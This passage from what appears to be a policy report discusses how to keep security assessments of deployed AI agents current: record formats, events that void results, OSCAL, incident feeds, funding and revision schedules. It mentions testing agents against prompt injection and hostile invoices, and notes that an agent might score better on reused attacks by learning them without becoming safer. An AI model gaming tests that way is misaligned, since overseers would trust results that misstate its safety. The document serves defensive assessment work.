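A good result applies to the agent that the auditor tested, and companies change their agents often. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard record for each deployed agent. Their working draft, which several of them wrote for the benchmarking body MLCommons, expresses the record as:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

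For a deployed agent D, S(D) is the scope of the claim, which covers how independently the agent works, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what contains it. E is the evidence, and F is the set of minimum results required. I identifies the agent and whoever issued the record. V specifies how long the claim lasts and which events end it sooner.

The draft sorts changes into those that void the record, require partial retesting or have no effect. This is more practical than repeating every test after every change, but it works only if the company hears about the change, and a supplier could replace the model without telling anyone. The draft is a proposal and has no results yet on whether such records prevent failures.

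Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, which would be too long for an agent unless they could be ended early. Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced version 5.2 ten weeks later. The table lists suggested responses to different events, both for one agent's assessment and for the checklist itself. The intervals are illustrative.

| Event | The agent's assessment | The checklist |
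|---|---|---|
| New model | Repeat the attack, data trust and memory tests | Usually no change |
| New tool or permission | Repeat the permissions, enforcement point and irreversible action tests before use | New item only if the tool brings a new kind of risk |
| New class of attack | Run a test for it within 30 days | New test, and a new claim if no existing one covers the harm |
| Serious incident at another company | Look for the same fault | Find out which item should have caught it |
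| Twelve months without any of these | Repeat the full assessment | Review every item and delete any that no longer help |

When a platform's record fails, Hsu and colleagues would also void the record of every agent that relies on it. This rule is sensible because one flaw in the platform could affect all of those agents, but it could suspend hundreds of them on the same day. A company should decide beforehand which agents' work its staff could do by hand.

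### Versions, data formats and incident feeds

Users can tell from a version number how much the checklist has changed. The authors might move from 2.0 to 3.0 when they change a claim, to 2.1 when they change a test or threshold, and to 2.0.1 when they correct the wording. Auditors should record the version they used with every result.

Tracking versions by hand would become tedious for a company with dozens of agents. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) provides standard machine-readable formats for security documents. It has separate models for a catalogue of controls, a selection from that catalogue, the security plan for one system, the assessment plan, the results and the list of repairs still to make. Identifiers connect these documents, so if the checklist's test for access tokens changed, the company's software could find every agent whose last result depended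 on the old test.

OSCAL describes controls and test results but does not run the tests, so a machine-readable file can still contain false statements. A company that automated its paperwork without automating any tests would repeat the federal agencies' mistake and produce untested claims faster. The best tests to automate first are those that software can run nightly, such as comparing permissions.

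Incident feeds could show which tests to prioritise. CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and sets federal agencies deadlines for fixing them. A similar feed for agents could list vulnerable tools and harnesses, but it would be harder to compile for prompt injection, which often has no single flaw or patch to list. Feeds also contain only what companies notice and disclose, so a lack of reports about an attack is not reason enough to remove the checklist item that prevents it.

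NIST could distribute part of the work through its National Checklist Program, a public repository of security checklists for particular products, such as operating systems and databases. Vendors, agencies and other organisations write the checklists. NIST screens each one and invites public comments before listing it, but does not guarantee it. Most of the checklists consist of technical settings, often with files that let software check them. A list of safe settings for a commercial invoice agent would suit the program, but the items on staged autonomy and approval quality would not, because the answers depend on how each customer works.

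### Who would pay

The repository leaves most of the upkeep to the people who submit the checklists. A vendor will usually maintain a checklist while it sells the product, but it has a reason to choose tests that its product passes. A volunteer project has less of a conflict of interest but may run out of time or money.

Cyber Essentials relies on fees. More than 340 certification bodies and 900 assessors deliver it, and DSIT says it costs the government little. Companies could pay for agent assessments in the same way, but they can then look for a lenient assessor. Those who sell assessments also gain from revisions that force customers to return, even if the revisions don't improve security.

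Fees are also a poor way to pay for the shared work of collecting new attacks, running trials and publishing failures, because an insurer that funded a trial would help its competitors as much as itself. Public funding, perhaps with a joint contribution from insurers, makes more sense. That funding is not assured, since NIST has said that even its agent overlays depend on resources. If money is short, one properly tested checklist would be more useful than several untested ones.

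### Slow principles and fast tests

Tests that stay the same soon give misleading results, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed, but frequent revision also causes problems. Auditors have to learn each version, buyers sign contracts that last for years, and a company can't tell whether its agent has improved if the test has changed. A small firm that has just met the requirements of one version may give up when the next comes out.

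A checklist could handle this by revising its parts at different speeds.

| Part | Example | Normal revision |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | An agent cannot approve its own payments | Every three to five years |
| Claim and pass threshold | The accounting system refuses a payment unless a person has approved that exact amount and account | Once a year |
| Test | Six payment requests, including one that nobody answers before the time limit | Every three months |
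| Attack collection | 300 hostile invoices, some of them unpublished | Continuously |

Part of the attack collection needs to stay the same so that results can be compared across quarters. Each quarter, 100 attacks could carry over while the other 200 are replaced. Results on the 100 would be comparable for a few quarters, until developers had trained their models on them. An agent that improved only on the unchanged attacks would probably have learned those attacks without becoming safer.

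Buyers could then name in a contract a yearly edition of the claims and require the supplier to pass the current tests for it, with 90 days to pass any new test. Because suppliers might object to committing to tests nobody has written yet, the contract could allow new tests only for claims in the named edition. New tests would then check the supplier's promise more strictly without changing it. The deadline would need to be shorter for an attack already in use against similar agents, and the buyer should be able to suspend the affected function in the meantime.

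The parts of the checklist that are revised slowly, such as its principles, will sometimes be wrong. If trials found that tired employees approve fraudulent payments however well the screen presents them, companies should not have to wait five years for a better principle than human approval. The checklist's owners would need a way to change a principle early, and should publish the evidence when they do.
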